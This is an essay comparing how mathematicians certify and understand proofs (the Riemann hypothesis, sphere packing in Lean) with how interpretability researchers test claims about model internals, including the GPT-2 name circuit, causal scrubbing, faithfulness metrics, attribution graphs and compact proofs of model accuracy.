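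*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) warns that people often quote Thurston's essay without its context. Thurston wrote it in reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had used his own work as an example of a great insight published without a complete proof. They said such work could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration". Thurston was therefore defending ideas that lacked a full written proof, which is the opposite of having a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis without an account of its ideas. His essay supports De Toffoli and Duede on what mathematics is for, but it gives no reason to think that understanding can replace checking. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn suggested that Thurston's analysis might suit other sciences better, since their tools for establishing reliability are much weaker.

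### Rewarding people who digest proofs

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, asks what mathematicians want when they say they want to solve problems. Tao starts with the goal of solving as many as possible and revises it each time mathematicians could meet it and still be dissatisfied. Many of the solutions could be wrong, so someone has to verify them. A verified solution might make sense to nobody, so someone has to explain it. Other mathematicians then have to referee it, accept it and use it in their own work. Finally, the result has to enter the standard theory of its field, with "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considers this last stage the slowest and most valuable.

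Mathematicians have mostly given credit to whoever finds a proof first. That worked reasonably well when proofs were scarce, because finding one usually required new ideas that others could use. Tao expects AI to produce verified proofs faster than people can write them up, referee them or teach them. He proposes giving less credit for being first and more for exposition, refereeing and finding the right proof. He also suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they could give a clear, expert-level talk about it. Tao would call a proof that nobody can explain "incomplete", even if it has been formally checked. De Toffoli and Duede judge such a proof more harshly.

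It is less clear who should do the explaining. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, says that whoever proves a theorem should explain it, at least by saying which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. Tao's proposal would also reward other people for explaining it. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch, whom McBurnett quotes, expect the old system of credit to collapse anyway. They compare theorems to gold in a city where strangers have just arrived with a philosopher's stone, which turns other metals into gold.

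Good exposition is also harder to measure than correctness. Tao warns that AI-written proofs can be too smooth. When people write up a proof, they often reveal which parts they found difficult, perhaps through an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, so readers know where to slow down. If an AI makes every step look equally easy, the proof may be pleasant to read but hard to learn from.

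*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 20 November 2026) ranks three new results from most to least "digested". The first is a proof, with a readable paper, that solutions to the Euler equations for an ideal fluid can break down in finite time. The second is a similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force. Its proof uses a computer to build an approximate solution, then shows that an exact one lies nearby. That strategy was broadly clear, but the paper still needed proper writing. Alpöge's proof was the least digested. All three results had Lean code, so they could not have been ranked by whether they had a formal proof.

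Work on explaining the Riemann proof began almost immediately. McBurnett reports that by the end of November, a team at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite it in about 300,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein had directed several AI systems to write a 265-page exposition, and Jimmie Adriazola had produced a 73-page account that identifies the steps still taken on trust. This supports the view that explanation can follow certification. But AI systems drafted much of this material, and Tao finds that they tend to dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones. A few days is also too short to tell how much number theorists have learned from it.

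A proof that AI helped to produce can come with both a formal certificate and an explanation that people can understand. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had heavy AI assistance with the Euler proof, as Tao notes, but they wrote it up for human readers as well as in Lean.

### The sphere-packing dispute

A formal proof can also be of little use to mathematicians who already understand the theorem. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska solved the problem of how densely equal spheres can fit together in eight dimensions. She and Sidharth Hariharan started a project in 2024 to formalize the solution. Math, Inc., an AI startup, offered to help, and its system Gauss filled 30 of the gaps in the project's code. According to the Lean community, the company then stopped communicating, and the team did not learn why for more than two months.

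EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* reports that Gauss completed the eight-dimensional case in five days, then formalized a larger proof for 24 dimensions in two weeks. The released code had about 200,000 lines.

Nobody had seriously doubted Viazovska's theorems, and much of the value of formalizing them lay in producing code that later projects could use. Bessis complains that the result had no intelligible interface, by which he means definitions and general theorems that other people can use without reading everything behind them. A formal proof can be correct even if all its lemmas are too specialized to use in any other proof. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich calls the missing work "canonization", which means making the code general, reusable and compatible with the rest of the library. This may require new definitions or even a different statement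 of the theorem. Patrick Massot, another expert in formalization, feared that companies would take the credit for finishing first and leave nobody a reason to do this work.

Math, Inc.'s public reply was mainly about its silence. Auguste Poiroux, who works there, told Scientific American that the company had not fully considered the consequences and had not meant to keep its progress secret. To make the code more readable, the company had Gauss shorten and reorganize it and improve its style (Math, Inc., 2026). Poiroux also joined the original team in writing a paper on the project, *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026). Some of the output may be reusable. Chris Birkbeck, one of the project's leaders, wrote on the Lean forum that Gauss had proved a result about modular forms that the main theorem did not need but that the team would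 eventually like to have in Mathlib. But shortening code does not give it an interface, which requires someone to decide which definitions and theorems other people will need.

### What understanding adds

Philosophers do not agree on what mathematical understanding is. Boston Review mentions one proposal that understanding means reconstructing the plan behind a proof, and another that it means having the abilities needed to carry out the reasoning. Buzzard's description is close to the second. He told Fortune (2026) that understanding something means making it "fit in your brain" so well that you could regenerate it from the idea.

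Buzzard's example is the claim that 131 × 137 is four million. He can reject this without a calculator, because the product of two odd numbers is always odd and four million is even. A computer could certify that the right answer is 17,947, but that certificate would cover only one multiplication, while the idea about odd numbers applies to every pair of them.

Knowing the idea behind a proof also helps people see which assumptions matter. Someone might certify the theorem that any two primes greater than 2 have an odd product. Anyone who knows why this is true can see that the numbers only need to be odd. People can delete an assumption from a Lean theorem to see whether the proof still compiles, but if it doesn't, they learn only that this particular proof used the assumption. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) points out that finding out which axioms a theorem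 needs has traditionally taken specialist training and come many years after the proof.

A proof can sometimes be generalized before mathematicians broadly understand it. Within ten days of Alpöge's release, Axiom had extended the method to a version of the Riemann hypothesis for families of number systems, though the extension still depends on three published theorems. Perhaps a few people, or an AI system, had understood enough of the method to adapt it.

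Understanding can also show people that they have asked the wrong question. Thurston describes beginners who have a computer print the first 10,000 primes and then realize they had no use for the list. The list is correct, so checking it again would not help. Alpöge thinks the difficulty of the Riemann hypothesis is a sign that mathematicians still lack the right concepts. Checking a proof can't reveal that concepts are missing, because a checker has to use the definitions it is given.

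### What an unreadable certificate could do for interpretability

A certificate nobody can read would be useful for some purposes in interpretability, even though the field exists to supply understanding. Suppose a company wants an AI system to manage its databases, and someone proves that the model will never issue a deletion command in response to any request of a certain form. The proof is too long to read, but a trusted program has checked it. If people can read the statement and agree that it describes the right commands and requests, the certificate could help them decide whether to deploy the model. An outside auditor could rerun the check without trusting the developer. Engineers could also use such a certificate to confirm that a repair had worked.

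But if the model did issue such commands, a certificate of that fact would not show the engineers which part of the model to repair or help them predict what the model does with requests of other forms. Software engineers know this problem from programs that work but are hard to change. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) looks for lessons that mathematicians could take from software. One starting point is his 1980s thesis, for which he analysed what programmers said aloud while maintaining code.

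A certificate would also be a poor way to discover a danger that nobody had thought of, because someone has to state a property before anyone can prove it. Some image models recognized fish partly by the fishermen's fingers, and a proof that such a model labels every photo in a collection correctly would not reveal this. Mathematicians can wait years for an explanation of the Riemann hypothesis, but developers retrain and replace their models. A certificate for one set of weights might not hold for the next, and if nobody understands why it held, developers may have to start again.

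Interpretability researchers now more often have the opposite problem. They can easily produce an explanation that people understand, such as the one for how GPT-2 small chooses between Mary and John, but it is hard to check whether the model works that way.

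## How are claims about model internals checked today?

Researchers mostly check an explanation of a model by interfering with the model. If certain attention heads in GPT-2 small copy the name "Mary" into the answer, switching those heads off, or giving them activity from a different sentence, should change the answer as the explanation predicts. Wang and colleagues ran several such tests on their circuit for the Mary and John sentences, and other researchers have since retested it.

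### Switching off a part

For these tests, Wang and colleagues measured the model's performance by subtracting the score it gives the wrong name from the score it gives the right one. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 generated sentences.

The simplest ablation sets a head's output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the network may rely on the head's usual output as a baseline. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way, so they used mean ablation, which replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". Because no name repeats, the average carries no information about which name to choose, but it preserves what the sentences have in common, including that a name should come next.

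Because of the backup heads, removing all three name mover heads narrowed the gap by only 5%.

### Copying activity from another run

Activation patching replaces a part's activity with its activity on another input. To test whether a head helps to choose "Mary", a researcher would:

1. Run the model on the Mary and John sentence and record the gap.
2. Run it on the same sentence with three unrelated names and record the head's output.
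3. Run the first sentence again with that recorded output in place of the head's own, and let the later layers continue as usual.
4. See how much the gap has changed.

A large drop means the head was carrying information about the names, but it doesn't show whether the head affected the answer directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues therefore developed path patching, which changes only what a head sends along a chosen route, such as straight to the output. Three heads near the end of the network, called name movers, directly widened the gap, while two others narrowed it. Wang and colleagues guess that these two "negative" heads stop the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

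The researchers then tested separately whether the name movers attend to the right name and whether they copy what they attend to. On average, they gave the right name 59% of their attention. When the researchers simulated full attention to a name, that name was among the head's five strongest outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Working backwards, the researchers found four earlier heads that steer the name movers away from "John". Patching them made the name movers attend to "John" more.

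Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, starting from the sentence with unrelated names and restoring one head's activity from the Mary and John sentence. The two directions can give different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce the right name, removing one changes nothing, but restoring one brings the name back. If both heads are necessary, removing one loses the name, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls these arrangements OR and AND gates, respectively, and combines both kinds of patching to tell them apart.

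### Three scores for a circuit

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every attention head outside it. They left the MLPs running, but the model could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. The circuit would therefore have been an incomplete account of how the model does the task, even with a perfect score.

Let F(M) be the average gap for the full model M, and F(C) the average gap when only the circuit C is left. The symbol ∖ means "without". The paper defines three criteria.

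**Faithfulness** means that the difference between the model's score and the circuit's, |F(M) − F(C)|, should be small. In 2022 this difference was 0.46, or 13% of the model's score of 3.56, so people usually say that the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance.

Completeness requires |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every set K of parts in the circuit. A circuit that includes the name movers but leaves out their backups will match the model until someone removes the name movers from both. The model will then recover because it still has the backups, but the circuit won't.

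**Minimality** requires that for every part v of the circuit, there is some set K for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Removing any part should therefore change F substantially, at least when that part's substitutes are already missing.

The circuit did well on faithfulness. It passed the minimality test, though some parts changed the gap by only about 1% of its original size. It appeared complete when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole groups of similar heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets by adding one part at a time, they found some for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original gap. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

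Faithfulness alone would also have been a poor guide to which circuit to trust. A smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads had a faithfulness score of 0.1, where lower is better, but it was much easier to show that this circuit was incomplete.

Nobody can check completeness for every set of heads, because even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* proposes statistical tests that have similar aims but avoid this search.

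### Testing what the parts do

A circuit could pass all three tests even if the researchers were wrong about what its heads contribute, because the scores depend only on which heads are included. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a method that also tests the explanation. A researcher writes the explanation as a diagram of simple steps and matches each step to part of the model. The diagram implies that some inputs are equivalent for a given part, so swapping that part's activity between them should not hurt the model's performance.

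For example, Wang and colleagues claim that the heads that detect a repeated name pass on where the name first appeared, not the name itself. If so, these heads' output on "When Alice and Bob went to the park, Bob gave a ring to" should work just as well in the Mary and John sentence, because Bob and John both come second. Their output on "When Bob and Alice went to the park, Bob gave a ring to" should make the model's predictions worse. Wang and colleagues ran this kind of swap and compared the damage with that from patching the four heads that steer attention. Changing the position did at least 88% as much damage, while changing only the name did less than 8% as much.

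Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a model by making, all at once, every swap of internal activity that the explanation allows. It works backwards from the output, replacing each part's activity with its activity on a random input that is equivalent according to the explanation. For parts that are irrelevant according to the explanation, the replacement can come from any input. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

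Redwood Research tried this on a small model that checks whether parentheses balance. Two pairs of claims about the model recovered 88% and 84% of its performance, but all three claims together recovered only 72%, because a more specific explanation permits more swaps. The team also studied induction, in which a model that has read "Aunt Sally" predicts "Sally" after the next "Aunt". A simple version of the usual explanation recovered 35%. They raised this to 86% by adding details, such as letting the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one.

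A false explanation can still pass these tests. For example, if every test sentence named Mary first, no swap could rule out the first-name rule. An explanation can also look more accurate than it is if it leaves out parts of the model that work against the right answer, such as GPT-2's negative heads.

The researchers who developed causal scrubbing were much less enthusiastic about it in later comments. One wrote that the method had given "mediocre results" on the GPT-2 name task and helped persuade the team to abandon interpretability. The same researcher doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. Another comment, about the percentages, reads, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A commenter replied that researchers had used causal scrubbing successfully on small models, and that an existing explanation of modular addition had held up well.

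### The score depends on the test

The 87% for the name circuit is no easier to interpret. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the circuit, changing details of the method that had seemed unimportant. They also compared seven earlier papers and found that no two had used the same combination of methodological choices.

| Change to the test | Effect on the name circuit's score |
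| --- | --- |
| Ablate connections between heads instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% in one version |
| Use activity from another sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position, not only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more sentences when computing the mean | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

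A score above 100% means the circuit separates the two names more strongly than the full model does. The last row involves only arithmetic. Suppose the full model's gaps on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's gaps are 3 and 1. The average gaps are 2.25 and 2, so the circuit scores 89%. But its scores on the individual sentences are 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%.

Scores for individual sentences also varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit did better when the repeated name came first. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single examples.

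Some of the disagreement disappears when researchers say exactly what they want to explain. Miller and colleagues studied tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit was known. One program calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. A connection in this model carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The connection seems essential under zero ablation, which sets its activity to zero and so destroys that information, but it seems irrelevant when researchers swap in activity from another input, because nothing changes. An earlier study had given three automated circuit finders lower scores because its answer key was based on zero ablation while the finders used swaps. With a matching answer key, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

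Researchers studying GPT-2 face the same choice between zero and mean ablation. With zero ablation, the circuit they look for must include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. With mean ablation, they assume the model will produce a name and test only how it chooses between names. Both methods are valid, but "87% faithful" means little unless the researchers say which they used.

### A common benchmark

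Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tried to make results comparable by fixing the tasks, models, swaps and scores. Their version of faithfulness is

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)],

where m measures the gap between two answers, N is the full network, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the network with every part ablated. A circuit scores 1 if it matches the network and 0 if it does no better than nothing. The benchmark measures f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, so that a method cannot win through a lucky choice of size.

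Mueller and colleagues also noticed that people use "faithfulness" for two goals. Some want to find the parts that help the model do a task, while others want to find every part that affects the result. GPT-2's negative heads belong in a circuit only under the second goal. The benchmark therefore has two scores, one that rewards good performance and one that penalizes any difference from the full model.

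For the name task, a private test set contains names and objects that appear nowhere in the public data, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit, so they could check some answers directly. The methods that were best at finding circuits either estimate how much each part contributes or learn which parts to keep. In a separate contest to find where a model represents a concept, the best method was one that researchers train on examples of the concept. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's ordinary activations.

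Mueller and colleagues take the clear differences between methods as evidence of real progress. That seems fair as a comparison of methods, but the best of the circuits compared can still describe the model poorly.

### More than one explanation can pass

Even with an agreed test, several explanations may pass it. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a small example. A network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and has six parts that compute

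x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂, and 0.

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Any value combined with itself this way gives 0, so when the network combines all six results, most of them cancel and the output is x₂.

One circuit that computes x₂ consists of the first part alone. Another consists of the second and fourth parts, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. The two circuits share no parts, but both give the right output on every input, and both fail if you remove any part. The first suggests that the network passes x₂ straight through, and the second that it mixes x₁ in and cancels it out. A third circuit, made of the first three parts, fails if you remove any single part but works if you remove the second and third together. Testing it by removing one part at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that it can't be made smaller.

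Méloux and colleagues found this kind of ambiguity throughout the small networks they studied. Besides the competing circuits, they found that several algorithms could match the same network under interventions, and that one algorithm could match it in several places. They suggest judging an explanation by several criteria. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* shows how this can help. In its toy network, several circuits scored perfectly on sufficiency and several on necessity, but only one ranked first when the author combined patching inside and outside the circuit.

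More criteria can rule out some circuits, but more than one may remain. Researchers also choose what form an explanation should take. In the 1990s, some researchers explained a network without circuits, as a machine that moves between a limited number of states (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

### Attribution graphs

The heads in the name circuit each do many other things in other sentences, so researchers who study larger models often build circuits from features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe Anthropic's method, which produces an attribution graph for a single prompt:

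1. Train transcoders to imitate the model's MLPs. In Anthropic's version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
2. Run the model on the prompt, and keep its attention patterns fixed from then on.
3. Add an error term wherever the transcoders' output differs from the real MLP's. With these corrections, the stand-in gives exactly the model's output on this prompt.
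4. Draw a node for each input token, active feature, error term and likely output. The strength of an arrow from feature s to feature t is a·w, where a is how active s is and w is the weight of the connection.
5. Remove the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output.

By default, the last step removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained. The remaining graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so people group similar features by hand.

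Without error terms, Anthropic's largest stand-in for an 18-layer research model predicted the same most likely next token as that model on only 50% of test prompts, a set that excluded easy ones. An error term can affect later features, but the graph doesn't explain where it came from. In the graph for a disguised request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had led the model to refuse.

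*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had a path from "Dallas" features through "Texas" features to the answer, "Austin", and a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". The researchers tested the longer path in the real model by suppressing the "Texas" features and activating "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", which should not have happened if it had only memorized that Dallas goes with Austin.

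The paper has many examples as good as this one, but Lindsey and colleagues selected them from their successes. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, but did not register their predictions in advance or compare methods blind.

The interventions were also fairly coarse. The team usually changed several features together, tried different layers, and used the layer with the largest effect. In more systematic tests, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the model. But when Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the stand-in and in the model, the results were similar one layer later and then diverged over later layers.

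Attribution graphs also don't explain why the model attends where it does, because step 2 fixes the attention patterns. A graph for the Mary and John sentence could trace the path from "Mary" to the output, but not why the name movers attended to Mary rather than John, which is most of what Wang and colleagues wanted to know.

### Are the features themselves stable?

Different training runs can give researchers different features to build a graph from. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features when they start from different random weights. The features also depend on the size of the replacement network. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, but each feature covered only some of the contexts. Larger replacement networks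 had narrower features.

This makes it hard to say that a model has one true list of features, or to combine results from teams that trained different replacement networks. A feature can still be useful, though, since changing it can have the predicted effect.

Labels are another source of error. Ameisen and colleagues could check features involved in addition on all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. They found that they had mislabelled several features when they had looked only at examples of text. They had labelled one "the sum ends in 5", but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Nobody can list every case for features about refusing requests, so such mistakes would be much harder to find.

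### Can anyone predict more with these tools?

A researcher who helped develop causal scrubbing now thinks researchers should give up on faithfulness scores and ask whether their techniques help with a practical task. Two results from 2026 differ on whether they do. *Would This Change Your Answer* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents could predict how a model's behaviour would change when someone edited the prompt. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the conversation. The agents may have used the tools badly, or the conversation may already have contained what they needed.

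*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* (ICLR 2026) had more success with attribution graphs. It trained a classifier to recognize mistakes in a model's written reasoning from the structure of the graph for each step. The structure was highly predictive, though the signs of a mistake differed between kinds of task. So the graphs contain information about what the model is doing. The result is weaker evidence for people's interpretations of the graphs, because a classifier can use that information even if nobody has labelled the features correctly.

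Lindsey and colleagues say that if their method found no problem in a model, this should only slightly reduce suspicion that the model was dangerous, because the method could easily have missed the relevant computation.

### What reviewers do

The name circuit went through ordinary peer review. Wang and colleagues reported 28 heads in the abstract of a 2022 workshop version and 26 in the version published at ICLR in 2023. They released their code, and GPT-2 small is public, so anyone can repeat the experiments. Miller and colleagues repeated many of them and released a faster library for such tests. At least one later method has recovered the published circuit in a different way. Replications by AI systems would need more care, because the systems may recall the published result. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 recites the circuit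 and credits it to Anthropic.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* appeared in a journal that posts its reviews online. Redwood Research published causal scrubbing as a series of blog posts, and Anthropic published its attribution graphs on its own website. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku because its weights are private, but they can try the method on open models with *circuit-tracer*, a public library that produces attribution graphs, including error terms.

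Corrections to claims about model internals are easy to miss. The team rewriting the classification of finite simple groups publishes a list of corrections, but doubts about the 87% score appeared in a separate paper by other people, and doubts about causal scrubbing appeared in comments under the original post. Someone who reads only the 2022 publications will see neither.

A mathematics referee can, in principle, check a proof using only what is on the page. An interpretability referee reads a report of experiments and can judge whether they bear on the claim, but must rerun the code to check the numbers and then decide whether 87% is good enough. A single counterexample refutes a lemma, as PSL₂(49) refuted a step in Walter's proof, but a sentence on which the name circuit fails may only confirm that the circuit is imperfect, which Wang and colleagues had already said.

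In both fields, a careful reader can catch some problems without running anything. Miller and colleagues point out that the name circuit specifies connections between heads, while the original faithfulness test ablated whole heads. This mismatch resembles one between a Lean proof's formal statement and the theorem in the paper. Geiger et al. (2025) offer a common mathematical language for patching, causal scrubbing and circuit analysis, which could make such mismatches easier to see.

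Interpretability researchers can also rerun experiments on the same model, an advantage that older mathematics lacked. Walter's mistake stayed in print for forty years, partly because checking the paper took great patience. Miller and colleagues could retest the name circuit within two years by changing one detail at a time.

### Evidence from a sample

Outside tiny networks, these tests cover only a sample of inputs. Suppose a model behaves as an explanation predicts on 3,000 random sentences from Wang and colleagues' 15 templates. A researcher can then be about 95% confident that it would behave differently on fewer than one in a thousand sentences from those templates. That is useful evidence, but it doesn't guarantee how the model will behave on any particular sentence, and it doesn't apply to sentences of other forms.

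In image-recognition networks, Hadad and colleagues found that circuits chosen by sampling could stop matching the model after even infinitesimal changes to the input. Ladner and Althoff report a related problem in language models, where paraphrasing a sentence can change which features of a replacement network are most active.

Wang and colleagues used their explanation to predict errors on sentences outside their sample. If GPT-2 finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They added a sentence that names Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one in which John gives something away. The model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% on the original sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

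This is some of the best evidence for the circuit, because the researchers used the explanation to find a failure outside their templates, though they admit that someone could have found it without the circuit. The heads that normally respond to the second "John" also responded to the second "Mary", which the researchers had not explained. The original tests could not have shown this, because the right answer never appeared twice in those sentences.

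## Can a claim about a network's internals be proved?

A proof could guarantee what a model will do on an untested input, which tests on a sample of inputs can't do. A trained network is a mathematical function with fixed weights, so people can prove theorems about it. Since 2024, several groups have proved theorems that draw on or describe what happens inside a network, which first required them to decide exactly what to prove.

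### What would the theorem say?

Some claims about networks translate easily into mathematics. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove statements about accuracy. Let M be the model, t an input drawn from some distribution, l the correct answer, and f a score that is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong. The theorem is that

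average of f(l, M(t)) ≥ b,

where b is a number such as 0.95.

Other statements compare two computations. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) compares a circuit with a short program meant to describe it, using a fixed set of prompts D. The circuit and the program are equivalent if they make the same choice on every prompt in D. Somani also defines a connection as necessary to the circuit if deleting it changes the circuit's choice on at least one prompt in D.

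Nobody has yet found a statement of this kind that means "this model is honest". Gross and colleagues' template would work for honesty if someone could supply the score f, a rule that takes a prompt and an answer and returns 1 when the answer is honest. Checking whether the answer is true would not be enough, because a model can make an honest mistake or use a true statement to mislead. The rule would have to depend on what the model "believes", and identifying beliefs in the activations requires an interpretability claim that researchers cannot yet state exactly.

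Someone could replace the claim that a model is honest with a more precise one, for instance that a certain feature stays inactive whenever the model answers questions of a certain form. A computer might be able to check that. But if the feature is mislabeled, the theorem will be true and have nothing to do with honesty. Mathematicians run the same risk when they misstate a theorem in Lean, but they at least agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says in ordinary language.

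### Axioms for an explanation

A theorem about accuracy or equivalence may cover only a network's final output, but an explanation of the network also covers the steps that lead to it. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal et al., 2024) proposes axioms for when an explanation describes those steps correctly.

They treat the network as a chain of components and the explanation as a chain of simpler steps, one for each component. They also require two translations, one from activations into the explanation's terms and one back again. Each axiom has to hold on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs, for every position i in the chain:

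1. Run the network up to component i and translate its activations. The result equals what the explanation gives after its first i steps.
2. Translate the network's activations just before component i and apply only step i of the explanation. The result equals the translated activations just after component i.
3. Replace the first i components with the first i steps, translate back into activations, and let the rest of the network continue. The final output does not change.
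4. Replace only component i with step i. Again the final output does not change.

Axioms 2 and 4 test the steps one at a time, and Palumbo and colleagues found that earlier work had usually done only that. Axioms 1 and 3 test whether errors add up across steps. If an explanation has 20 steps and each is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, every step is right 95% of the time, but the whole explanation could be wrong on every input.

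Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be made true. Each formula has ten clauses and up to five variables, so there are at most 32 ways to assign "true" and "false". They concluded that the first layer reads the clauses. In the second layer, 34 neurons respond to formulas that particular assignments make true, and the model outputs "satisfiable" if any of the 34 is active.

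The explanation of the first layer matched the network on all 80,000 test formulas. There were two explanations of the neurons, one detailed and one simpler. The detailed one got the pattern of active neurons wrong on about 18% of formulas, and the simpler one on about 31%. But replacing the neurons with the detailed explanation changed the model's answer on 1.3% of formulas, while replacing them with the simpler one changed it on only 0.3%. A comparison based only on final answers would therefore have favored the explanation that was less accurate about which neurons were active.

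The axioms don't define when two internal states are equal. Palumbo and colleagues tested a published explanation of a network that does modular addition. When they rounded its intermediate values to one decimal place, one step of the explanation failed on essentially every input. When they counted two states as equal if both had the same effect on all later computation, the explanation matched perfectly. Both definitions are reasonable, but the axiom means something different under each, so a reader has to know which one the researchers used.

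These percentages also come from test sets. The axioms make an interpretability claim exact enough to prove, but Palumbo and colleagues only estimated how often the axioms held.

### Proofs that use the mechanism

Gross and colleagues proved their theorems about very small networks. Each network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It has one layer, one attention head, no MLP, and about 8,300 weights.

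The simplest way to prove that such a network is accurate is to run it on every input. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs, so this takes about a minute. But each extra number in the input multiplies the work by 64, and with 20 numbers there would be more than 10³⁶ inputs. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work, and running the network on half of the inputs can prove a lower bound of about 50%. Gross and colleagues wanted to know whether understanding the network would let them prove a higher bound for the same amount of work.

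Their proofs use a program and an argument on paper. The program takes a network's weights and returns a number. The argument shows that, for any weights, this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. A complete proof consists of the argument and a record of the program running on one particular network. They measure a proof's length by how much arithmetic the program does.

They first studied one network with ordinary interpretability methods. Its attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies that number to the output. Increasing a number by 1 makes the head attend to it about 3.4 times as strongly. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

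This structure allows a much shorter proof. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from the four positions. Gross and colleagues used this to show that the network must be right on an input if it is right on certain simpler ones, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. For example, to cover the input 12, 50, 31, 40, it is enough to check inputs such as 12, 50, 12, 40 and 31, 50, 31, 40. The program then goes through combinations of three numbers rather than four, and it can reuse most of its calculations.

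To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues also had to stop going through combinations of three numbers. Instead, they found the worst case for different parts of the network separately, which can be far too pessimistic. Suppose one part contributes 10 when a certain number is odd and 0 when it is even, and another part does the reverse. Together they always contribute 10, but each part's worst case is 0, so adding the worst cases gives 0. Adding the two contributions for each value of the number before taking the worst case gives 10. They used a version of this trick, which doubled their bound.

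| Method of proof | Approximate arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Bound parts of the network separately, with the trick | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Also simplify two of the matrices, with a careful bound on the error | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
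| The same, with a standard bound on the error | 2²² | 0.0003% |

They wrote 102 proof strategies, consisting of the first two in the table and 100 variants of the shorter kind, and ran them on 151 networks trained from different random starting weights. The explanation came from studying only one of these networks, but the strategies worked on the others too. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds. Among proofs of about the same length, the bound was usually better for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, though this relationship was fairly loose.

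### What does a compact proof tell us?

Each theorem is about the network's accuracy, not its attention to large numbers. Running the network on every input proves a better bound without any explanation of how the network works. So a compact proof supports an explanation indirectly, by showing that assuming it can save a great deal of work and still give a good bound.

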